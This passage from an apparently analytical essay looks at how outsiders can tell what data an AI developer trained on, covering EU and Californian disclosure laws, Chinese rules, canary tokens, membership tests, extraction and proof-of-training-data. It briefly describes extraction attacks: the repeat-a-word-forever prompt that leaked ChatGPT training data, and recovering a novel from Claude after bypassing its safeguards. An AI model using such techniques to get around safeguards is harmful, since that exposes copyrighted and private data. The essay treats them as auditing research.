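The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found no provider that named the websites it crawled. Reddit has sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. Details of Anthropic's pirated library came out through a lawsuit.

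Maynard adds in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that no registry collects the summaries and no auditor tests them. Readers learn little from the size bands, since SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is in the same top band as Gemini 3 Pro. The AI Office may still get more information from developers than the public can. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and the lab cites press reports that the Office is investigating the summaries.

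### California and China

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted work or personal information. On synthetic data, developers have to say only whether they used any, and may explain why.

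California's AB 2013 defines synthetic data generation as a process that starts from "seed data" but doesn't expressly require anyone to identify the seeds (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). A court could plausibly still treat a seed collection as one of the datasets "used in the development" of a system, in which case the summary the law requires would have to include the collection's sources or owners, but this reading is untested.

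Enforcement of California's AB 2013 is also uncertain. The law sets no penalty and names no enforcement procedure, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. In the first disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data only in broad terms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

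Musk's company xAI sued to overturn California's training data transparency law (AB 2013), arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP, which supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). According to Lawfare, the level of free-speech scrutiny the appeal judges choose could decide whether transparency laws outside California survive.

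China instead regulates the data itself and has providers answer to officials, not the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to use data and base models "from lawful sources", respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for personal information. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data. A Chinese regulator can therefore demand far more than the public gets from a Californian web page, but an author cannot see the answer. DeepSeek's model card for V4 gives the public only a general assurance that the company acquires and uses all data legally.

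### Testing the finished model

Authors can plant unique strings, called canary tokens, in their documents. If a model later reproduces one or assigns it an unusually high probability, that is evidence that the model was trained on the document. The test has a known rate of false alarms, which is rare in this field. If a publisher draws one string at random from 1,000 candidates and plants only that one, a model that never trained on the document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the highest probability of the thousand.

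Missed cases are the bigger problem, because a large model seldom learns a random string from a single page. Johnny Wei and colleagues (2024) tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on random strings that happened to be in its training data, and could reliably detect only those that occurred at least 90 times. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted invented sentences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Medium-length sentences were undetectable even after 100 repetitions, while longer ones repeated 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.75.

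Membership tests can be run on ordinary text, with nothing planted in it. They rely on models predicting text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they have not. Their accuracy is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen text from the training data above a randomly chosen text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a paper by Michael Duan and colleagues, who found that these tests barely beat guessing on language models in most settings. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) used much stronger tests, which involve training many comparison models, and still got an AUC below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

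An AUC of 0.7 is weaker than it sounds. If the scores of texts the developer used and texts it didn't use form bell curves of equal width, a test set to wrongly flag only 1% of the unused texts will catch about 6% of the used ones.

A newspaper could average the scores over 10,000 articles, which would make even a faint signal stand out. But it would also need 10,000 comparable articles that the developer didn't use, and it rarely has them. Articles published after the model's cut-off date differ in subject and vocabulary, and a test can pick up that difference rather than whether the model was trained on the articles. For this reason, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove that a model trained on someone's data. They accept tests that use canaries, which are strings chosen at random from a larger set and planted in the data, because the strings that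 weren't planted provide a fair comparison.

The most persuasive evidence comes from extracting training text from the model itself. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it output other text. They recovered more than 10,000 verbatim training examples this way for about $200. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites this attack as a reason to treat a model as a container of data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% from GPT-4.1.

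A model is very unlikely to reproduce most of a novel by chance, so false positives are rare when testers extract that much text. A failed extraction shows very little, because models memorise only a small part of most texts and developers train them to refuse to reproduce them. A successful extraction doesn't show where the developer got the text, since copies of a famous novel are all over the web.

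### Replaying the training run

A developer could instead prove which data it trained a model on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of parameters. Shavit's earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), described how such a check might work.

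The verifier reruns selected stretches of training, much as Chan and colleagues' proposed data trust would, but without seeing the developer's secrets. The developer hands over only hashes of its data and of the saved snapshots of the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer can't edit the record later without detection. The reruns happen on a computer cluster with no outside connection or permanent storage, and the verifier learns only whether each one reproduces the next snapshot.

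Choi and colleagues add two safeguards. The developer commits in advance to the random number that determines the order of the data, so it can't search afterwards for an order that makes a false record fit. Models also briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so the verifier checks whether each snapshot is unusually good at predicting the documents listed just before it. In experiments on models far smaller than today's frontier models, these checks caught a wide variety of cheating, including every attack known from earlier work.

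Small additions are harder to find. Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 stretches and adds undeclared data to ten of them. A verifier who reruns 20 at random has about an 18% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 260 reruns, which repeats about a quarter of the training. Chan and colleagues worried that a developer could train first on its own scraped collection and then on the approved data. A training record that begins with the random starting parameters addresses this.

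According to Shavit's paper, rerunning training exactly is especially hard in reinforcement learning when a learned model supplies the reward. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires developers to keep this kind of record.

### One article, rewritten

Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation of a hospital merger and plants two markers in the page, a hidden canary string and the name of an invented consultant. A crawler collects the page, and an AI developer's model restates it as twenty questions and answers. The developer trains on those and deletes the page. It is unsettled whether this infringes copyright, but the newspaper can't ask a court to decide unless it finds out what happened.

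| Check | If the developer trains on the article | If it trains only on the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's server log | Shows that a crawler copied the page | The same, but not what happened next |
| Random canary string | Works if repeated often enough | Fails, because the rewriting drops the string |
| Invented detail | Works if the model learns it | Can still work, if the rewriting keeps it |
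| Membership test on the article | Weak | Close to useless, since the model never saw those sentences |
| Extraction | Works if the model memorised the text | Yields at most a few quotations |
| Proof of training data | Shows the article | Shows the questions and answers, but not their source |

A newspaper's server log helps only if the developer's crawler visited the newspaper's own site and identified itself. The log won't show copies the developer got from Common Crawl or a blog.

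The invented detail should survive rewriting, since a faithful rewriting has to preserve facts. Rewriting may even make it easier to detect. The Kimi team found that models learn facts better from varied wordings than from repetition, and that should apply to false facts too. Xinyue Cui and colleagues (2025) proposed marking datasets with fictitious knowledge for much the same reason, and an outsider can test for it by asking the model questions. A newspaper can't print falsehoods for its readers, but it could show them only to crawlers. Even then, a developer that compares several reports of the merger might discard a detail found in only one.

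Another check looks for training on a particular model's output rather than on a particular article. Some developers can watermark their models' output by biasing word choice in a pattern that only a secret key reveals. Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned partly on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern, which can be detected with high confidence even when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. This could help OpenAI or Anthropic show that a rival had distilled their models. It does not help a newspaper when a developer rewrites its article with the developer's own model and trains on the result.

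### Records inside one company

Buying data leaves a contract, an invoice and a supplier with its own copy of the files. Ross bought its memos from LegalEase, so Thomson Reuters could compare them with Westlaw's headnotes. If Ross had generated the memos' questions on its own computers and deleted the drafts, Thomson Reuters would have had much less evidence. An inspector who arrives after training may find only the finished text. Even that may be gone, because a developer has little reason to keep the millions of attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning.

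Developers could be required to keep the records that a sale of the data would have created. Rights holders and NGOs asked for part of this while the EU was drafting its form for training-data summaries. According to slides from the AI Office (2025), they wanted the summaries to include information on the model behind any synthetic data and on "data-cleaning standards". The final form covers the models that generated the data. A fuller record would add, for each batch of synthetic text, the exact version of the generator, the prompt, the seed text, and the random numbers used to select its words.

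A record of a model's training data is small enough to store. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens used for the K2-Horizon models would make about 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A 32-byte hash of each document would take up 320 gigabytes in total, which fits on a laptop, and the text itself would take up roughly 40 terabytes.

Checking would also take much less computation than replaying training. The verifier picks documents at random, runs the recorded generator on the recorded prompt and seed, and checks whether it produces the same text. If 1% of the documents have false records, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Large models don't always give identical output on different hardware, so the verifier might only be able to confirm that the recorded text is a likely output of that prompt. Combined with a proof of training data, which shows that the recorded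 documents are the ones the model learned from, this would close much of the gap in the newspaper's case.

The first link remains weak because a developer could rewrite the investigation off the record and then falsely record the result as seed text written by its own staff. To catch that, an inspector would have to account for all the developer's computing or rely on an employee to report it. A record is still worth having because a developer that falsifies it leaves evidence of intent.

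The other objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets, since prompts and seed collections are among the things developers guard most closely. Shavit's sealed cluster is one way to avoid this, because the verifier would see only whether the records match. Published summaries could be less detailed, giving the total amount of synthetic text and the main sources of its seeds. PleIAs has already published the list of Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH, though this revealed little that was secret because the articles are free to everyone. The Commission has said it will revise its form where experience shows the need, so the EU could add both items without a new law.
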